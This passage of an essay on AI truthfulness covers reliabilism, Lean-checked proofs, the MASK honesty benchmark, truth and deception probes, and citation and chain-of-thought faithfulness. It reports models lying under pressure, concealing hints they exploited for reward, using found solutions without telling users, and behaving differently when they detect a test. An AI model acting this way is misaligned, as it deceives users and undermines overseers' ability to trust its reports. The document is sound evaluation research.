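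Ariane 5 fits Durán's reply well, since a missing check explains the failure. It also fits Buijsman's view, because the flights of a different rocket were the wrong cases to judge from. The wrongly identified suspect is a harder case for both, because a program that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will occasionally pick out an innocent person even if its developers have tested it thoroughly and on the right kinds of cases.

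In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) offer another way to take serious errors into account, by requiring a higher success rate when more is at stake. In a well-known example they use, you drive past a bank on a Friday, see long queues and decide to pay in a cheque the next day, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. Your memory seems good enough if a delay would cost you a small fine, but not if it would ruin you. Similarly, a 96 per cent success rate might be good enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a robot that maps radiation.

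Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect what a person knows or is justified in believing. Making the definition of truthfulness depend on the stakes would be awkward, because the same sentence, produced in the same way, could be truthful in a quiz and untruthful in a hospital. It seems simpler to keep the definition fixed and demand greater reliability in hospitals.

Even high reliability may not justify using a system. Smart and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people tend to adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, and that reliability alone does not morally justify some consequential uses. They want a "wrapper" of robust human processes around a system's outputs. For instance, a court might let a suspect challenge a face recognition match, however good the program's record. A content account of truthfulness faces the same limit,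 because even a true output can be the wrong basis for a decision if the person affected had no chance to contest it. The argument therefore does not count against defining truthfulness by reliability.

### Does a reliable origin make a true answer better?

The swamping problem, introduced earlier with the coffee example, is an objection to giving reliability any value of its own. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable process makes future success more likely. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's espresso will probably be good too, which you couldn't expect from an unreliable machine that made a good one by luck. Similarly, suppose two chatbots each give the right date of birth for one politician, one by looking it up with a method that succeeds 98 per cent of the time and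 the other by guessing the day of the year. The first has a 98 per cent chance of being right about the next politician, and the second has a chance of about 0.3 per cent.

This reply assumes that the user will keep using the same system. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and never uses it again gains nothing from its future reliability, and a developer may replace the model at any time. The extra value also comes from having access to a good method, which doesn't improve the output the user already has. So the reply gives us a reason to care whether a system is reliable, but a weaker reason to call one true output more truthful than another.

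### The user's part in the process

Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán and Formanek describe the reliable process as if it took place entirely inside the computer. A belief forms only when a person reads and interprets the result, so the person's judgement is part of the process. Their example is a robot that helps emergency services investigate hazards such as dirty bombs. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an operator who does not know this could misread the map of a contaminated laboratory.

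The same holds for the chatbot that is right on 99 per cent of well-documented questions and 60 per cent of obscure ones. If a novice believes everything it says, about 96 per cent of the beliefs they form will be true. If an experienced user sees the same outputs but ignores the answers about obscure people, 99 per cent of the beliefs they form will be true.

The user's experience matters for a theory of justified belief, but a definition of truthful output should not depend on it, because the same answer would then be truthful for an experienced user and less so for a novice. Schmidt and Blatt distinguish the reliability of the computer from that of the computer and user together. A definition of truthful output needs the computer's reliability, while advice on whether to believe the output needs the combined reliability.

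Most users cannot work out either figure, so Schmidt and Blatt, much like Evans and colleagues, want independent certifiers. The certifiers would test how people use a system as well as how it performs. Developers would have to give them a list of the main design choices and expected problems, so judging a system by its reliability still requires knowing something about how it works.

Without a certifier, people fall back on the cues they use for any unfamiliar source. Magnus discusses five of them and argues that chatbots make each one less useful:

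- Authority: a trustworthy source usually has a reputation to rely on, but Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of what people say and no separate model of the world.
- Style: people who write like physicists usually know some physics, whereas a chatbot can copy the style without the knowledge.
- Plausibility: an absurd claim is a warning sign, but a plausible one is little reassurance, because a chatbot may word a guess as confidently as a fact.
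- Calibration: people test a source on what they already know, then trust it on what they don't.
- Sampling: people compare several sources, but asking the same chatbot again, or another like it, adds little.

Magnus wrote about ChatGPT 3.5, and parts of the argument are out of date. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so a user can open the source and judge its authority directly. The chatbot may be how the user found other sources, which gives one answer to Magnus's question of why anyone who consults them should use a chatbot at all.

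The argument about calibration has held up better. Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well about a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, then give terrible answers about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. This unevenness misleads people. If the chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time on well-documented questions, a user who tests it on 20 of them has an 82 per cent chance of seeing 20 correct answers (0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82). The user might then trust it about the local politician, where it is right only 60 per cent of the time.

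### Adding a checker to the process

Checking a method's outputs and discarding the failures can make the method more reliable, but the check has to be independent of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But the gauge was her only source of information about the tank. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was correct can be a similar mistake.

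Even an imperfect independent check can help a great deal. Suppose a program compares a chatbot's answers to obscure questions with public records, and passes 95 per cent of the true answers and 10 per cent of the false ones. If 60 out of 100 answers are true, 57 of those pass, along with 4 of the 40 false ones. About 93 per cent of the answers that reach the user are then true, although the chatbot has not improved. The user gets no answer to the other 39 questions.

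Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and it was in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November a research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that this proof also has a Lean certificate.

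Nobody has to trust the AI system that found such a proof. The system might have failed 999 times for every success, or have no concern for truth, and the proof that Lean accepted would be just as good. With that failure rate, the search alone would be very unreliable, but the search and the checker together are about as reliable as the checker. How we describe the process therefore makes an enormous difference, and here the right description is fairly clear. Luck also matters less, because a proof found by chance still contains everything needed to check it, whereas a correct date of birth doesn't show whether the chatbot guessed it.

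Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that it expresses the intended conjecture. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the conjecture in a way that is easy to miss. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. A person who overlooks this could end up with a valid proof of the wrong claim. A statement can also include a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but empty.

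## The MASK test of whether models say what they believe

The belief-based process account equates truthfulness with honesty, so testing for truthfulness in this sense requires finding out what a system believes separately from what it says on the occasion in question. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't require this, because a proof that passes is sound whatever the system that found it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested for honesty by asking each model about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to lie.

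### How the test works

MASK has 1,500 items. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and kept the other 500 private. Each item concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). Each also has a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Some of these prompts are requests for invented statistics or disinformation, or for the next part of a draft that already contains falsehoods. In others, the system prompt (the instructions a business gives a chatbot before any user writes to it) privately supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else.

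The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. They ask about the proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter and the answers agree, they ask two related questions as well. If everything fits together, the answer is the model's belief, B. Otherwise they record that it has no belief.
3. A second language model reads the replies and notes which answer each one commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing.
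4. A program compares S with B to measure honesty, and B with the facts to measure accuracy.

MASK skips the second step when the system prompt supplies the facts, and assumes that the model believes them. Accuracy here is the share of a model's answers to neutral prompts that are true, so a model can lie constantly under pressure and still have perfect accuracy.

Suppose the pressure prompt for the poverty item is an instruction to draft a press statement for an agency that wants to boast that it has almost ended poverty. There are nine possible outcomes.

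| Neutral answers | Press statement says "above 5%" (true) | Press statement says "not above 5%" (false) | Press statement avoids the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "above 5%" | Honest, accurate | Lie, accurate | Evasion, accurate |
| Always "not above 5%" | Lie, inaccurate | Honest, inaccurate | Evasion, inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | No belief | No belief | No belief |

A content account and a belief-based account disagree about two of these outcomes, both in the middle row. On the belief-based account, a model that wrongly thinks poverty was below 5 per cent is honest if it puts that in the press statement and lies if it writes the true figure. The second case should be rare, since the prompts push models towards falsehoods.

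### Knowing more without lying less

The full results cover 32 models, which lied on between 13 and 63 per cent of items. None was explicitly honest on as many as half. These four show the range:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
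| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o usually got the facts right when it wasn't under pressure to lie, but it contradicted itself on nearly half the items when it was. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63 per cent of the prompts.

The MASK paper also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation with computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more computation tended to know more but also appeared to lie more.

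The second figure needs care because the honesty score is the share of items on which a model did not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86.9 per cent against 73.4), mainly because it rarely both had a belief and took a clear position. When the models did both, Llama lied 49 per cent of the time and Claude 36 per cent. Ren and colleagues reran the comparison without the items on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened, and it vanished when they counted an item as a lie if the model lied in any of ten runs. It is safer to conclude that scale did not make these models more honest than to conclude that it made them less honest.

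Later results suggest that the developer's choices matter more than scale. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private items, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning has an honesty score of 95.3 per cent, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released within months of it, has 55.9 per cent. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, argues that the trend has reversed and more capable models now lie less, though it concedes that the correlation is not strong and that something else, such as the amount of training on human feedback, might explain it. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one researcher's preview of results for seven newer models, reports that most of them fit the old downward trend in honesty, but two are far more honest than it predicts and are also among the most accurate.

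Scores have not risen steadily even within one company. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 per cent in 2026, up from 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 then reported a lower score than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When pushed by a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning it identified the claims as false, but it complied because it judged the request to be "low-harm". The model still came second among Claude models on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark described earlier, so its knowledge had held up even though its honesty score fell.

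Anthropic also had other AI models investigate Mythos 5.1 in thousands of simulated scenarios, where it appeared somewhat more honest than its predecessors. One measure in that audit was unprompted deception, whereas MASK mostly measures how models respond when prompted to deceive. People disagree about whether a model that says something false on request is lying.

### Playing a part

Under the definition that Ren and colleagues adopt, a lie is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark is therefore not lying, since he does not intend the audience to believe it. But Ren and colleagues do not check for this intent. They rely on realistic situations in which the output could deceive someone, and they left out obvious fiction and silly requests, such as asking a model to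 say that the Moon is made of cheese. Some of the remaining prompts still ask outright for a position the model rejects. According to Scale Labs, these make up 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories and about half of the disinformation prompts.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed the grading for this reason. In its version, MASK-Rectified, a response is not a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90. An earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9 per cent, above the limit of 50 per cent in xAI's own safety framework, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. The models differ as well as the grading, so these figures cannot show how much of the drop comes from excusing role-play. Grading one set of answers both ways would.

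Excusing role-play is right in principle, but it matters whether the audience knows it is role-play. Nobody is deceived when someone asks a chatbot for a moon-landing conspiracy theory to use in a story. But if a company privately gives its chatbot the facts about a product and tells it to say otherwise to customers, they don't know about the instruction and can be deceived, even though the chatbot is playing a role. About a quarter of MASK's items have this second structure, with the facts in the system prompt. A grader that excused every persona would exclude some of the most important cases.

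Ren and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that their labels identify lies. After GPT-4o answered, they asked it a question designed to take it out of its persona and checked whether it disowned its answer. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell its statement was false. But an actor would also disown his line after the show, so the result does not settle whether the model had asserted anything.

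### Consistency as a mark of belief

The comparison also depends on treating the neutral answer as a belief. Ren and colleagues leave open whether LLMs believe things as people do. They use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives without pressure and that is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which is some evidence that the checks detect more than chance agreement.

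If a model fails the consistency checks, MASK does not judge whether it lied. By MASK's standard, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Adam Kalai's birthday when it gave three different dates, so none of them could be a lie. Nor would the chatbot that guesses a local politician's date of birth have a belief about it, even if it guesses right. The test therefore does not cover many hallucinations.

A defender of the belief-based account can accept this. Stating a date flatly without any belief about it is a fault, but it is closer to the indifference that the Bullshit Index is meant to measure than to lying. On this view, the honesty score should leave such items out instead of counting them as successes. MASK's accuracy score counts them as errors. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses.

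MASK counts a chatbot as honest if it has learned the wrong date and gives it every time. Ren and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside honesty, since a user who wants to know when the politician was born needs a system that does well on both. The accuracy score also gives some protection against strategic delusion, because a model that came to believe a convenient falsehood would lose accuracy on that question.

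Consistent answers may also come from something other than belief, which is harder to rule out. A model could have learned a stock reply and adapted it to the related questions, or kept up a persona throughout. A critic who suspects this will want evidence from inside the model.

### Probing for truth inside a model

While an LLM processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every word-piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. To train one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run each through the model and save the activations at the last word-piece. Then they fit the probe, whose simplest form is

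*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*).

Here the *h*s are the activations, the *w*s are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *b* and the weights until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, while the LLM stays unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

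Azaria and Mitchell reported in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that a slightly more complex probe classified statements on new topics correctly 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), used no labels. They looked for a pattern in a model's activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Across six models, this method answered questions correctly about 4 per cent more often than the models did when asked directly. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts led the models to give wrong answers. A belief-based account needs results like this, in which a model's activations indicate something different from what it says.

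Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed in basic ways. A probe fitted to ordinary statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France also rejects "Paris is not in France", so a probe that had found the model's beliefs should classify both correctly.

They also argue that a probe could pass such tests by detecting popularity instead of truth, since in most collections of statements, the true ones are also the ones that most people accept. The method of Burns and colleagues would not expose this, because negating a claim reverses its popularity as well as its truth. If nearly everyone accepts a claim, hardly anyone accepts its opposite. The difference between popularity and truth matters most for common misconceptions, where a model may represent both what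 people think and what is true.

Labelled probes have a further drawback as a test of honesty. The labels record what the researchers know, so fitting trains the probe to match the facts even where the model is sincerely mistaken. Even a probe that detected truth perfectly would wrongly classify a chatbot as dishonest for repeating an incorrect date it believed.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that LLMs have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, much as it helps animals that evolved only to survive and reproduce. This is their reply to the common argument that a system trained only to predict text has no use for beliefs. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and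 the model should use it in producing its answers.

Researchers can test the last condition by altering the activations. Marks and Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and got models to treat false statements as true and vice versa. Ren and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models so that their activations moved towards those they had when told to be honest. Honesty on MASK rose by 6.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 13.1 for the larger. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively, so training the activations had no clear advantage.

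The trouble with negation now looks less serious, though the worry about popularity remains. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), traced the negation problem to two patterns that earlier probes had combined, one that follows truth and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Fitting a probe to both affirmative and negated statements separates the two patterns. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that some models have no consistent pattern for truth, but that more capable models tend to have a stronger one. It also found that probes fitted to simple statements can work on logical variations and question answering.

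Other researchers have tried to detect deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on the model Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations by mistake, their probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. They still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. They fitted probes to examples of instructed dishonesty and role-play, so it is also unclear whether a probe like this could distinguish lying from playing a role.

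By 2026 Anthropic was using a tool that turns a model's activations into a plain-language description. Another AI model reads the descriptions and looks for places where they differ from what the first model said. Anthropic used the tool mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1, in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and found cases where the model seemed to think a caveat mattered but left it out of its answer. MASK would miss these because it covers only false statements, not omissions. It would also miss a habit that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1. When the files for a coding task already contained the solution, the model used it without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time.

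### How neutral is the neutral answer?

Ren and colleagues ask for a model's beliefs under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Developers train models extensively to play that role, so the answer under this neutral prompt may reflect what the training rewarded. If a developer trained a chatbot to deny an embarrassing fact in every setting, its neutral answer would match its answer under pressure, and the test would record it as honest.

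A trained-in denial would lower a model's accuracy on MASK, because Ren and colleagues include only verifiable propositions and the denial would conflict with the answer key. Contested questions have no answer key, so only a reliable probe could help detect a denial there. Pressure prompts can cause the opposite problem if they change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that report new evidence for a claim, since a reader may sensibly come to accept the claim.

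A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, evidence from the model's internal workings linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Those figures come from simulated scenarios, not MASK, but MASK's public prompts have been available since 2025 and a capable model might well recognise them.

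It is hard to predict which way this would bias the score. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested might answer more honestly than it otherwise would. Or it might write the falsehood because it has decided that the customers and the press statement are imaginary and nobody will be deceived. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often its models are aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes their behaviour, or in which direction.

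## Citations and stated reasoning that may not show how an answer was reached

Someone reading a chatbot's answer can't run MASK on it, but they can look at the source link or written reasoning that often comes with it. These may not show how the model reached the answer, even when the source supports it and the reasoning is convincing. The model may have taken the answer from somewhere else, and the written reasoning may have had no effect on it. Researchers test for this by changing what a model reads and checking whether its answers, citations and explanations change to match.

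### Support from a source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. The system must supply a passage, P, along with its sentence, s. The evaluator first fills in whatever the sentence leaves to context, so "he was 25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The sentence meets the standard if an ordinary listener would then agree with the statement "According to P, s".

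In this example, the passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The sentence passes because a listener can work out his age from these dates. If the passage had misprinted his year of birth as 1942, the false sentence "He was 26" would pass and the true sentence "He was 25" would fail.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether a sentence is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other tests. Their standard, like a content account, does not depend on how the system produced the sentence, but it compares the sentence with a document instead of the world. The comparison with a document makes the standard easier to apply. For example, two economists who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree on what a particular report concludes about it.

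Google DeepMind (2024) built a benchmark, FACTS Grounding, on the same idea. Each of its 1,719 examples gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. Other language models then judge the response. They reject it if even one claim lacks support in the document. They also reject it if it doesn't properly address the request, since a model could otherwise pass with a vague answer, such as that a company's revenue fell because the company "faced challenges".

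In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported scores for 15 models, from 29.3 per cent for o4-mini to 74.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 per cent by March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that models had to answer from memory but 5 points lower on grounding, so knowing more facts does not guarantee a better grounding score.

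The judges make many mistakes. The benchmark's designers compared them with human raters on 320 responses, of which the raters considered 79 per cent grounded. The published figures imply that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed about half of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 17 per cent of the grounded ones, while the other, GPT-5, missed about a third and wrongly rejected 27 per cent. Averaged across the two judges, this set would have scored 70 per cent rather than 79, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that 24 per cent of a model's responses went beyond the document or ignored the request.

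### Definitions of hallucination

Researchers often call an unsupported claim a hallucination, but they also use the word for a false one. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) compares several definitions using a program that turns data, such as a restaurant being Italian and cheap, into sentences. Dušek and Kasner call the output a hallucination if it does not follow from the data, and an omission if the data do not follow from it. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

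| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "An Italian restaurant" | Omission | Not covered |
| "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| "A vegetarian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic hallucination |
| "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic hallucination |

Van Deemter combines the two schemes by asking whether the output follows from the data, whether the data follow from the output, and whether they contradict each other. None of these tests depends on the actual restaurant, so if it happens to be vegetarian, the second description is true but still a hallucination.

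It is hard to define truthfulness without any reference to the world. In a pilot study of computer-written advertisements, van Deemter encouraged the people checking them to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The data did not support these claims, but a dissatisfied customer would have trouble proving them false in court. As he acknowledges, overlooking them changes the question from whether the output follows from the data to whether it is likely to be true. When someone asks a chatbot an open-ended question, there may be no set of data to compare with the answer, so a checker can ask only whether the answer is likely to be true.

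The common definition of a hallucination as an output that is false *or* unsupported combines two criteria that can conflict. A model that silently corrects the misprint in Harrison's year of birth replaces a false claim with an unsupported one. Its hallucination rate rises or falls depending on whether the evaluator counts unsupported claims or false ones.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

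A document can support a sentence even if the model did not get the sentence from that document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. If a user asks for the capital of Germany and one retrieved document states that it is Berlin, the model might take the answer from that document and cite it. It might also have learned the answer in training and then looked for a document that agrees. The user sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

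Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have been retrieved and have causally affected the statement. If a model answers from memory and then finds a citation, they call this post-rationalization.

To look for it, they had Command R+, a model designed for RAG, answer questions using five Wikipedia documents. They then copied a few words from its answer into a document it had not cited for those words, and asked again. The document that originally supported the answer was usually still available. A model that cited documents for their meaning should have ignored the added words.

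In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

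Both groups used the Natural Questions dataset, with these results:

| Where the researchers planted the words | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated document | 12% | 10.8% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. This difference explains only part of the gap in the second row, since the words reappeared in at least 60 per cent of answers even when nobody had planted them. The two studies also used different models, prompts and planted phrases.

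Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting any words, a control that the original study lacked. The control made little difference for unrelated documents, which the models cited only 0.2 per cent of the time without a plant. It matters a great deal for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these documents 79 to 90 per cent of the time after planting, but it had cited them 100 per cent of the time before. The 13.0 per cent figure counts only citations attached to the relevant claim and is based on only 69 cases.

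Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as up to 57 per cent of citations being post-rationalized, and Khan and Bhuyan write of roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Both figures measure how often a citation moves when someone plants a lure, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Even if the citation moves, the model may have used the article about Ledger the first time. Conversely, a model could answer from memory, making all its citations unfaithful, but choose its supporting document so carefully that the lure never moved them. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent reading of the moved citations. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the passage it cited did contain some of its words.

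A more direct test would change the fact itself. If the document named Bonn as the capital and the model still answered "Berlin", the original document probably hadn't determined its answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest a test of this kind but did not run it. Even this test would leave some cases unclear. If the model has learned that the capital is Berlin and also reads it in the document, and either would have been enough, deleting the sentence from the document wouldn't change the answer. But it seems wrong to conclude that the model didn't use the sentence.

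Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had made from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on questions about web text. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points. But the agents had to use documents chosen for them, so they might behave differently when they search for themselves.

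### Planted hints and written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can help with hard problems because the model's own words become part of the text it continues, but those words may not describe what determined the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models rationalise answers that come from superficial cues in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A).

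Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned using it. On average, Claude's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent.

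Researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Tests like these infer the cause of an answer from a change in the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. An experiment with many questions can account for this variation on average, but it can't establish which individual answers the hint changed.

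Later results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although the test used only one kind of hint, which appealed to sycophancy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. Explanations from every model tested helped, raising the share of correct predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The best removed about a third of the errors.

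A model's explanations can be informative on average and still badly mislead someone about a particular answer. In one case, a model explained its decision in a dilemma about pedestrians, then made a decision that contradicted this explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. First, a model may settle on an answer and invent the reasons afterwards, which researchers can detect by planting hints. Second, it may need to write something to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or cutting the reasoning to see how the answer changes. Third, it may hide information in its choice of words. If the model does worse when its reasoning is paraphrased, the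 exact wording was contributing to its performance.

No leading developer publishes results for all three. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That control would make deliberate concealment easier, though it doesn't show that the model misdescribes its reasoning.

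### Statements about the process itself

Suppose a chatbot gives a politician's date of birth and adds, "I found this in the official register." The claim about the register is true only if the chatbot found the date there, so a content-based account needs a fact about the process to judge it. Someone with the politician's birth certificate could confirm the date but would not know from it whether the chatbot had found the date in the register.

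The sentence is still true because it matches the facts, which here are about the chatbot, so the content account does not become a process account. But the account loses a practical advantage, since an evaluator can no longer ignore how the system works.

A log of the chatbot's searches would show whether it consulted the register. The explanation "I chose option C because this drug thins the blood" is much harder to check, since no log records which consideration determined the choice. It also contains two claims. The first is that the drug's effect is a good reason to choose C, which a doctor could confirm. The second is that this reason led the model to choose C, which is false if the model would have chosen whichever option the Stanford professor was said to favour.

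A chain of thought often sets out an argument without stating that the argument produced the answer. Leaving out the hint can make the chain of thought false if we read it as a report of how the model decided. If we read it only as an argument, every sentence may be true, and the missing hint is an omission, like Mary's silence about her date with Valentino. The narrow standard of Evans and colleagues would allow this omission.

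Faithfulness also differs from the other process accounts. A model that has no access to what determined its answer may sincerely give the wrong explanation, which is honest but unfaithful. A chatbot that guesses and says so gives a faithful explanation, but its method is unreliable.

### Whether faithfulness matters if the citation checks out

A user who opens the register and finds the politician's date of birth has good evidence for it, even if the chatbot remembered the date before finding the register. People, too, often look up references for things they already know. On this view, a citation provides evidence and, like a machine-checked proof, needs only to be correct.

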